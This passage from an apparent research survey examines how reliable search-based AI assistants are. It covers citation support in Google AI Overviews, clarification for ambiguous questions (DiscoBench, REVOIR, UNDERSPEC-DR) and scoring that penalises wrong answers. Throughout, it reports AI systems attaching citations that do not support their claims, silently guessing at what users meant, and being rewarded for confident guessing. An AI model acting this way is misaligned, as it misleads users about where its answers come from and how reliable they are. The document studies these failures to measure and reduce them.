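Xu and colleagues measured the same kind of error in Google's AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into claims and compare 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
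|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Absent from all the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% |

Before rounding, the last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Most of these claims were missing from the cited pages. For example, one answer stated that AXS was selling Coachella tickets, but no cited page mentioned AXS. A smaller number conflicted with a source. One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would only loop around the Moon. *Retrieved but Not Read*, by Walters and colleagues, counted a citation as unfaithful only if its page contradicted the answer. By that looser standard, the rate here would be closer to 3% than 11%.

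The 11% is probably too high as a measure of Google's errors. The software didn't read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures had also often changed by the time the software fetched the page. But the test was lenient in one way, because a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it.

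Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for health questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, and checked statements against the pages cited for them. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages advised this.

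Xu and colleagues found 94.8% support for health claims, but from only 74 Overviews on trending searches. HealthBench questions are longer and more complicated than those searches, and the two teams used different checkers and different rules for what counts as support. The two results differ too much to average, and a single "citation accuracy" figure for AI Overviews would mean little without the questions and the support rule used to produce it.

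### True, supported and drawn from the source

Suppose renewals take six weeks. If the assistant writes "six weeks" and cites a page that lists only fees, the claim is true, but the page doesn't support it. If it writes "three weeks" and cites an outdated notice that gives that figure, the claim is false even though the source supports it. The model might also write "six weeks" from memory, and the software might then attach a page that happens to give the same figure. In that case the claim is true and the citation supports it, but the model didn't draw the claim from the page.

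A checker can give separate verdicts on the first two questions. *CompareDR* judges the citation using only the page originally cited, and judges the fact using all the evidence. A better source found later can show that the claim is true, but it doesn't change the verdict on the citation. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal reports, divides the citation test into three steps. It checks whether the cited law or case exists, then whether the report describes it faithfully, and finally whether it applies to the claim, since a real and accurately described case can still concern a different legal question.

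Neither verdict shows where the model got the claim. Agnoli and colleagues graded Overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between the grade and the share of statements that the cited pages supported. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, against 39.2% for those with citations. This is slight evidence that some Overviews draw little on the pages they cite. The model may have answered mostly from memory, or Google may have matched sources to a finished answer, but the study can't distinguish these from other explanations, such as outdated sources.

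To test directly whether an answer comes from the retrieved pages or from the model's memory, one could run the same question with and without the pages, or change a figure in a page and see whether the answer changes too. Where the answer comes from matters most when facts change. A model that writes "six weeks" from memory will keep writing it after the waiting time rises to eight, and software that looks for a page matching that answer may well find an old one.

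### When the check repeats the mistake

A checker often has the same gaps as the writer, especially if one model does both jobs. Among the 14 models that Qiu and colleagues tested, those that made fewer errors in their own Chinese descriptions of people and things were also better at locating planted errors in Chinese text (correlation 0.83). This suggests that writing and checking rely on much the same knowledge, so a model that writes poorly about a subject is likely to miss errors about it too. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites earlier work showing that small models correct themselves only with a strong external checker.

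The remedy is to add a second checker that has its own evidence and judges from it instead of from memory. Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents. Each checked a set of claims alone, then compared its verdict and evidence with another agent's and chose between them. In every pairing, the combined verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review. All three agents ran on OpenAI models, two of them on the same one, so the gain didn't depend on a different company's model. The researchers concluded that the available evidence limited the result more than the choosing agent's skill did.

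People benefit from a second checker too. Specialists with PhD-level training in the subject checked claims with known answers, most of them containing a planted error, and judged only 60.8% correctly. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from agents, they reached 90.9%. But when a specialist was right and the agent was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer about one time in six.

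Searching only for confirmation is a separate failure that a new checker can repeat. A query that contains the expected answer favours pages that agree with it, and a checker that accepts anything on the topic will then pass the claim. GPT-Researcher's results show the effect of such lenient checking. It accepted about three-quarters of the unsupported claims, and Huang and colleagues attribute its low precision to loose topical matches. With a larger search budget, its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

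A better checker uses an open question, such as "What does the fast service cost, and since when?", and then compares the answer with the claim. Chain-of-Verification also did better with open questions, though it used no search. DeepFact-Eval's detailed follow-up questions cut the acceptance of unsupported claims to about a quarter. This is good evidence for asking about specifics, but only indirect evidence for neutral search queries, because DeepFact-Eval differs from GPT-Researcher in several other ways. A cautious checker would also run one search for evidence against the claim, such as "passport fast service fee increase".

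Even a neutral search can mislead a checker when several pages copy the same source. Suppose four travel sites repeat an old notice that gives a passport fee of 120 dollars, and the passport office's new fee list gives 150. A checker that counts pages keeps the wrong fee because four of the five pages support it. A checker that traces the four sites to the old notice can treat them as one source and choose the fee list because it is newer. Signs of copying include shared wording, identical mistakes and links to the same notice.

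This remedy has weaker evidence than the other two. It follows from the arithmetic of independent sources, but the evaluations of DeepFact-Eval and HalluHard's judge don't measure how often a checker mistakes copies of one source for separate confirmation. *DEER* does score the diversity of a report's references. That would catch a report that cites one website ten times, but it might miss one that cites ten websites carrying the same press release.

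## Handling what the user left unsaid

A reply can pass every check against its sources and still answer the wrong question, for example by giving the waiting time for the standard passport service to a user who meant the fast-track service. When a detail is missing, the assistant can infer it from context, answer for every plausible value, assume one value, or ask the user.

### Details that context can supply

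Time, place and version are often the easiest details to fill in. The examples in the table come from *Knowing but Not Showing*, which sorts ambiguous questions by what they leave open.

| Missing detail | Example | Context that might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | A year mentioned earlier in the conversation |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (American and British dates differ) | The country in the user's profile |
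| Version | "Who played Annie?" (there are films from 1982, 1999 and 2014) | A film named in the previous message |

Evidence about what a user left unsaid varies greatly in strength. Someone who asks "How long does a renewal take?" almost always means now, but the language of the question is weak evidence of place, since someone writing in English could be applying to any of dozens of passport offices. An assistant that fills in a detail should state it in the reply, as in "For an Irish passport renewed online, six weeks". The extra words take a second or two to read and let the user spot a wrong assumption.

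Other gaps are harder to notice. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. Human annotators often gave this kind of missing scope as the reason a question was ambiguous. The models in the study gave this reason much less often, and more often suggested that a name could refer to several people or things. An assistant that misidentifies the gap will probably ask the wrong question about it.

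### Answering every reading

If context doesn't show which reading of a question the user meant, the assistant can cover all the readings in one reply. Much of the research on this builds on AmbigQA, a 2020 collection of real Google questions. Its annotators found several plausible answers to more than half of the questions, and wrote a clarified question for each answer. ASQA, from 2022, added long answers that each cover the different readings of a question.

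A single search often misses some readings of an ambiguous question. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2024) checked the passages that one retrieval returned for ASQA questions. The passages contained all the reference answers for only 34.6% of the questions, some of them for 49.7% and none for 15.7%. The check looked for exact wording, so it may have missed some paraphrased answers. The paper's method searches for each reading separately.

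1. **List the readings.** A model identifies the ambiguous part of the question and explains the ambiguity. A second prompt uses that explanation to write clarified questions. "Who played the Weasley brothers in Harry Potter?" becomes one question about Ron, another about Percy, and so on.
2. **Search for each one.** Software retrieves passages for every clarified question, then drops the passages with the lowest average similarity to the whole list.
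3. **Verify.** A model checks whether the remaining passages answer each clarified question.
4. **Adapt.** If the passages answer at least one of them, the model writes its reply from the passages. If they answer none, it replies from memory.

The table shows GPT-4's results. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a long answer covers the correct answers to the different readings of a question.

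| Method | Score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 38.5 | 5.9 |
| One retrieval | 39.6 | 18.9 |
| Repeated search for missing readings | 41.8 | 53.1 |
| Diversify-verify-adapt | 42.0 | 27.1 |

The method matched repeated search in about half the time, but it beat a single retrieval by only 2.4 points. In an assistant today, it may discard a page that answers one unusual reading of the question very well but doesn't address the others, because it averages the similarity scores. It also falls back on memory, which is a poor choice for facts that change, such as passport waiting times.

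Covering both readings works well for the passport question, as in "Six weeks by the ordinary service, or two by the fast one." It gets clumsy when a question has many readings. In the AmbigQA sample that *Knowing but Not Showing* used, 575 ambiguous questions had 2,460 clarified versions, or about 4.3 each.

### Why a search seldom shows which reading the user meant

Web pages can show which readings of a question exist, but they rarely contain anything about which one the user meant. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test of this problem with 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, that each require a chain of facts. The researchers started with questions that had one right answer, then blurred or falsified one to three details in each, which produced 463 ambiguous points.

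| Kind of ambiguity | Share of points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several things fit | 38% | A game by Pathea Games that "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* |
| A false detail | 27% | A country nicknamed the "Land of Hajimi", which does not exist (the user meant the Land of Windmills) |
| Time or version | 24% | A spring football match in which a certain player came on as a substitute, which he did twice |
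| Unclear criterion | 11% | A city in the "top three" for beer festivals, which could be Munich (worldwide) or Harbin (within China) |

In the first example, a search turns up awards for both games. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue, and it may never read anything that reveals the mistake. The agents were often better at spotting false details, probably because the search results contradicted those details. They had more trouble when several candidates fitted or the criterion was unclear, since each candidate looked fine by itself.

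### DiscoBench: searching, guessing and asking

Tao and colleagues gave eleven models the same search tool and used Gemini 3 Flash to simulate a user. When a model asked about the right ambiguity, the simulated user gave it a prepared clue, such as the name of an award.

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro solved the most tasks, at 43.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.8%. GPT-5.4 solved 27.5%, but usage-policy filters stopped it on 37 questions. The ambiguity caused much of the difficulty, since Doubao reached 71.4% and Gemini 81.0% on versions of the questions without it.

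The researchers then added a warning to the prompt that the question might be ambiguous, with an instruction to ask when necessary.

| | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| Tasks solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Tasks solved, Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| Tasks solved, average of ten models | 28.6% | 33.7% |
| Detecting ambiguity (F1), average of ten models | 45.3 | 64.9 |

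The warning improved detection far more than it improved final answers. One reason may be that a task usually fails if any step fails. An agent that handles each ambiguous point correctly 80% of the time gets three out of three right only 51% of the time.

Asking at the right moment and asking a good question were separate skills. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked roughly one question in every 14 tasks, but 95% of its questions were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 79% of its questions were on target.

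For nine of the models, Tao and colleagues also compared what the agents did at 146 ambiguous points that all nine had reached. An agent passed if it found the right answer at that point.

| What the agent did | Points passed, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

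The success rate for guessing is close to that of a coin toss between two candidates, which fits the idea that reading more pages doesn't help an agent learn what the user meant. But the agents chose these behaviours themselves and probably search longer at harder points, so the gap between 56.5% and 51.9% is weak evidence that the extra searching did any harm. MiniMax-M2.7 did slightly better when it searched more.

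The 93.4% also overstates how well asking would work in practice, because the simulated user always had a clue that would settle the question. A real user may have forgotten which award the game won, or may not be available to answer. A gap of nearly 40 percentage points is still good evidence for asking when the user does have the missing detail. The agents mostly didn't ask. They searched and then asked at 23% to 55% of the points, depending on the model.

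### Well-cited reports on the wrong question

The DiscoBench tasks have short answers that are right or wrong. In a long research report, the damage from a missed detail can be harder to see. In October 2026, Wen and colleagues published UNDERSPEC-DR, a test of what happens to such reports when the request leaves something out.

They began with real requests from three junior researchers, who reworded their questions when a report disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information that the original lacked. The original left out scope (such as a period or a patient group) in 45% of those cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some omitted more than one of these. The team then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets.

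Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every report against the needs expressed in the complete question. The stripped questions leave out whichever of the three kinds of detail the original had. The scores below are out of 100.

| Complete → stripped question | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
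|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 → 29.4 | 47.7 → 30.8 | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 → 21.5 | 52.4 → 37.7 | 39.1 → 21.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 → 33.4 | 43.8 → 20.7 | 43.1 → 25.9 |

Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also lowered most scores. Removing preferences lowered them less, and the drop was often not statistically significant.

The problem did not show up in citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them. A document that merely doesn't contradict a claim doesn't count as support. Citation precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. One complete question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its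 score fell from 83 to 42.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the judge marked each report against a question the agent never saw. No agent could work out that "a fungus" meant *Duddingtonia flagrans*. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much the user loses when a detail is missing than of how sensibly the agents handled the gap. Some details didn't matter. For example, a report on how methotrexate treats eczema got full marks with or without the words "moderate-to-severe".

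On questions stripped of their scope, the agents' search queries drew less on the user's wording and more on terms found in neither the question nor the retrieved pages. This suggests that the agents filled the gap from parametric knowledge. They usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, depending on the test set, and the other two agents did so in 2% at most.

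In the remaining runs, the agent stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, quality fell more in these runs than in those where the agent noticed no gap. Agents are more likely to notice large gaps than small ones, so these runs may have had harder questions, and the result doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful. A fair test would use the same question in every run and require a stated assumption in half of them.

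### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

A model may fail to ask because it misses the ambiguity, or because it notices the ambiguity and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing*, from May 2026, tried to separate these two causes with 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate test, they were told only to answer it, with or without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table shows six of the ten models.

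| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Asked the user about an ambiguous question, without → with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% → 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% → 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% → 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% → 0% |

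Nine of the ten models flagged more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked the user to clarify more than 5% of them. The paper concludes that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it, which overstates how well several of them recognise it. Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear questions almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did distinguish the two to some extent, so they did recognise some ambiguity without asking about it. The many doubtful labels in AmbigQA add some noise to all these figures.

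Retrieved passages raised the models' average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and led them to ask clarifying questions even less often. This fits what Xie and colleagues found about over-searching.

The paper suggests that training is the cause, because it rewards replies that people rate as helpful, and a direct answer usually looks more helpful than a question. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. All ten models are also old now, so the rate below 5% may not apply to current assistants.

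### When to assume, answer both or ask

More questions aren't always better, since each one costs the user time. Suppose a question has two readings, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and asking costs 0.2. If the likelier reading has probability $p$, assuming it is worth

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)(-1)=2p-1,$$

and asking is worth $1-0.2=0.8$, provided the user's reply settles the matter. With the readings at 70% and 30%, assuming yields 0.4 and asking yields 0.8, so the assistant should ask. Assuming wins only when $2p-1$ exceeds 0.8, which requires the likelier reading to be above 90%.

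The assistant may also be able to answer both. If the time and distraction of a second answer reduce the response's value to the reader by 0.1, answering both is worth 0.9.

| Probability of the likelier reading | Assume | Ask | Answer both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With these values, answering both readings is the best choice unless the more likely one has a probability above 95%. Each additional reading lowers the value of the reply by another 0.1, so a reply that answers four readings is worth 0.7, and asking is better.

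All these numbers are invented, and the right choice shifts with them:

- **A costly mistake.** If the assistant is about to submit a non-refundable application, a wrong guess might be worth −10. Assuming then beats asking only above about 98%. Answering both is no longer possible, because the assistant can submit only one form.
- **An absent user.** If the user is asleep and a question would hold up the work until morning, asking might cost 0.7. Assuming then wins above 65%.
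- **An easy correction.** If the user will spot a wrong guess at once and put it right at a cost of 0.4, assuming is worth $1-0.4(1-p)$. At 70% that comes to 0.88, which is more than asking.
- **A model that lacks the facts.** Let $q$ be the chance that the model answers correctly once it has the right reading. Asking then beats assuming only if $q(1-p)$ is above 0.1. At 70/30, this means that $q$ has to exceed one third.

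The weak point of the rule is $p$, because an assistant has to estimate it and the methods for doing so are unreliable. For the passport question, it would have to estimate the probability that this user would pay for the fast service, perhaps from one old receipt.

### Estimating what a question is worth

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a working method called REVOIR. Before each reply, REVOIR estimates the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the result from learning something before acting.

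1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants (five in the question-answering test) and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions. For each one, it imagines the user's answer under the different guesses, updates the weights, and scores the reply it could then give.
3. It subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks only if the best question is still worth more than replying now.

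In an older approach, the model keeps asking whichever question most reduces its uncertainty until little remains. This can lead to unnecessary questions. For example, the model may not know whether a trip is for business or pleasure, but the answer doesn't change the passport office's waiting time or the date of the flight. In a test on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that use this approach were about as accurate as REVOIR but required 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

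A second test involved cooking tasks in a simulated household, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. REVOIR, using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users, satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A version of the model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as a model that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

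In a run with Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Users had to clarify less in total, even counting those corrections, while every other method needed more clarification than it did without corrections. Extra reasoning did not replace the explicit calculation. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was raised above "low".

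Language models played the users in both tests, so the results don't measure the effects of real impatience or confusion. REVOIR also evaluates only one question ahead. In the passport case, the answer may depend on both which booking the user means and whether the fee is acceptable. If neither fact is useful without the other, the method could rate each question as worthless and ask neither.

A question that reads well isn't necessarily useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small question-asking model to customer-service agents. Without any questions, the agents completed 15.4% of the retail and airline tasks. With about four questions per task from the untrained model, they completed 14.9%. Training the model on another model's ratings of question quality lowered the result to 13.2%. Training it to ask questions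 that make the user's true goal more predictable raised the result to 17.8%, with 1.3 questions per task. With 165 test tasks, differences of two points could partly be luck, but asking more questions clearly didn't help.

### Letting the model read its own samples

REVOIR needs many calls to the model. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, May 2026) describes a simpler procedure called Belief-Augmented Generation. The model answers a question ten times, and software pastes all ten answers into a new prompt. The prompt instructs the model to answer if they largely agree, ask the user if they address different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. Semantic entropy reduces the same evidence to one number, whereas here the model reads the answers themselves.

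The researchers tested six models without search on 1,832 AmbigQA questions. By default, the models asked for clarification or abstained only 3% of the time. The table gives accuracy for three of the models against one intended reading of each question. The last column shows results for the best of three prompts, with the models using the procedure both before and after any clarifying question.

| Model | Original question | Clarified question | Belief-Augmented Generation |
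|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 60.2% |

The last column excludes every question on which the model abstained, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. Most of the gain for the Qwen models came from abstaining on questions they would have got wrong. That can be useful, but it leaves the user without an answer.

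In the middle column, giving Qwen3-8B the exact meaning of the question raised its accuracy by less than a point, because it usually lacked the fact either way. Gemini gained almost ten points. The decision rule's condition on $q$ covers this difference, since a clarifying question doesn't help a model that can't answer the clarified version. Search should raise $q$, so an assistant that can look things up has more reason to ask.

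The procedure was poor at distinguishing ambiguity in the user's question from a gap in the model's own knowledge. Depending on the model, 55–64% of the questions it chose to clarify were labelled ambiguous, compared with 52–55% of those it answered directly. Some of its clarifying questions assumed ambiguity that didn't exist. For example, when the samples named different actors for one role, a model might ask which adaptation of the film the user meant, although there was only one. Baan and colleagues consider this better than giving one of the wrong answers, and it probably is, but it will confuse a user who knows the film.

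### What a coding agent should look up first

The difference between looking something up and asking the user is unusually clear in software work, because the agent can inspect the whole project. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove most of the detail from 500 real reports of software problems. Six models then tried to fix the problems using the full report, the short one alone, or the short one and a simulated user who had the full text. This user replied "I don't have that information" to anything the full report didn't cover, which gave the models less help than the prepared clues in DiscoBench.

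Requiring the models to ask questions raised the share of problems they solved by up to 74% compared with guessing from the short report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. When asking was optional, the six models (all now old) rarely asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, with 89% and 84% accuracy.

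The researchers sorted the answers into two kinds. Some gave details about how the software should behave, which often only the user knows, and others gave the locations of files to change, which the agent can find in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained file locations in 12% of cases. It solved 67% of the problems with them and 61% without, so it could mostly find the files itself. The much weaker Deepseek-v2 obtained them in 31% of cases, and solved 13% of the problems with them and 5% without. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations than without (52% against 55%), and often searched the code for them anyway.

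For a capable agent, then, a question about file locations mostly wastes the user's patience.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

Developers set defaults for handling what users leave unsaid in their written policies. OpenAI's Model Spec treats a misunderstood request as a safety risk when the model can act, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the relevant rule from an earlier version as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which allows both assuming and asking.

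The list classes this rule as a guideline, and OpenAI says developers and users can override most of the Spec's guidelines. A company that builds a passport assistant could therefore set its own rule about when to ask the user.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour and describes it as partly a target to train towards, so the written rule doesn't measure what the models do. A developer who needs to know how often a particular model asks before it acts has to test that model with incomplete requests like the ones its users send.

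## Measuring how reliable the whole system is

An assistant tested on realistic requests answers some correctly, answers others incorrectly and abstains on the rest. The usual summary is the share of right answers, which scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Someone who books a flight based on an answer also needs to know how often the assistant is wrong.

### Five measures from one table

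Suppose a passport assistant receives 100 questions. It abstains on 20 and states its confidence in each of the other 80 answers. These results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 18 |

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers divided by all questions | 52/100 = 52% |
| Coverage | Answers given divided by all questions | 80/100 = 80% |
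| Error among answers given | Wrong answers divided by answers given | 28/80 = 35% |
| Calibration error | Gap between stated confidence and the share right in each row, averaged over the answers | (50 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.20)/80 ≈ 0.14 |
| Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over the answers | 16.9/80 ≈ 0.21 |

For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds only $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$, while a wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$. Lower is better.

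An assistant can reduce its error rate by answering fewer questions, so the error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage. If this assistant abstained whenever its confidence was 60%, the error rate among its answers would fall from 35% to 20%. Coverage would fall to 50% and accuracy across all questions to 40%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the assistant had got worse.

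Calibration error can also mislead. If the assistant stated 65% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, because 52 of its 80 answers are right. But the stated confidence would no longer help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score would rise to 0.23, because it also penalises confidence that fails to separate the two.

### Making wrong answers cost more than abstentions

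If a test scores only accuracy, guessing can't lower the result. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests work this way and so encourage developers to build models that guess. Under the rule they propose, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The instructions tell the model the threshold $t$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

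$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points from answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right expects to lose 0.2. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9.

With a penalty of 3, the 50 confident answers in the invented table earn $40-30=10$ points, and the other 30 answers lose $54-12=42$. An assistant that followed the rule would abstain on those 30 and keep the 10 points. With a penalty of 1, it would answer them because its stated confidence of 60% is above the threshold. Only 40% of those answers are right, so it would lose 6 points on them. The rule rewards judging well when to answer, but an overconfident model can't follow it well.

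### AA-Omniscience: what models do when they don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1. Its original test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search or other tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

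The hallucination rate in this test is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate. Replies that are not correct make up $1-a$ of the total, so wrong answers make up $(1-a)h$, and the net score is

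$$a-(1-a)h,$$

multiplied by 100. The passport assistant in the invented table has an accuracy of 52% and a hallucination rate of $28/48\approx58\%$, which gives a net score of 24.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but the formula implies a hallucination rate of about 69% ($(68-46)/32\approx0.69$). Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%.

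The table compares two of these models with two from the original test. Carbon's accuracy, Fable's hallucination rate and the older models' net scores come from the formula. The fifth column leaves out partial answers.

| Model and year of test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |
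| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but gave over four times as many wrong answers. Haiku 4.5 had a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The hallucination rate is therefore not the chance that a given answer is wrong, although it is easy to read it that way. (The 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two years aren't directly comparable.)

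A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three, so its net score was at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 test.

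The gap between models depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon's score would drop from 54 to about 45 and Fable 5.1's from 46 to about 2. This comparison puts Fable at a slight disadvantage, because the prompt didn't include a 3-point penalty and the model might have abstained more often if it had. The comparison still matters for a medical or legal service, where a wrong answer can easily do more harm than a right one does good.

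The test measures parametric knowledge well, but it is of little use for studying incomplete questions because Jackson and colleagues rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. For example, they rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. The original set also had few questions about recent facts. Fewer than 2% of its questions first became answerable in 2025.

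### Four runs that locate a fault

The difference between a memory score from one test and a search score from another is not a reliable measure of the benefit of searching, because the tests differ. FACTS, a benchmark Google released in December 2025, makes this mistake easy because it reports both kinds of score side by side. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated summary, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The summary's conclusion is that models are much more reliable when they can search.

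The two scores come from different sets of questions, so the 43-point gap for Claude doesn't measure how much search helps. Some of the gap may come from easier questions and some from abstentions, since the related model Claude 4 Sonnet declined to answer 45% of the memory questions.

A better test asks the same questions in four ways:

1. **From memory.** The model gets only the question.
2. **With live search.** The model can search and open pages.
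3. **With the right page.** The tester puts a page that contains the answer in the prompt.
4. **With the right page and the missing detail.** The tester also adds what the user left unsaid, such as the country or the type of service.

The table gives invented results for two passport assistants.

| Questions answered correctly | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 35% | 35% |
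| With live search | 60% | 60% |
| With the right page | 72% | 90% |
| With the right page and the missing detail | 94% | 94% |

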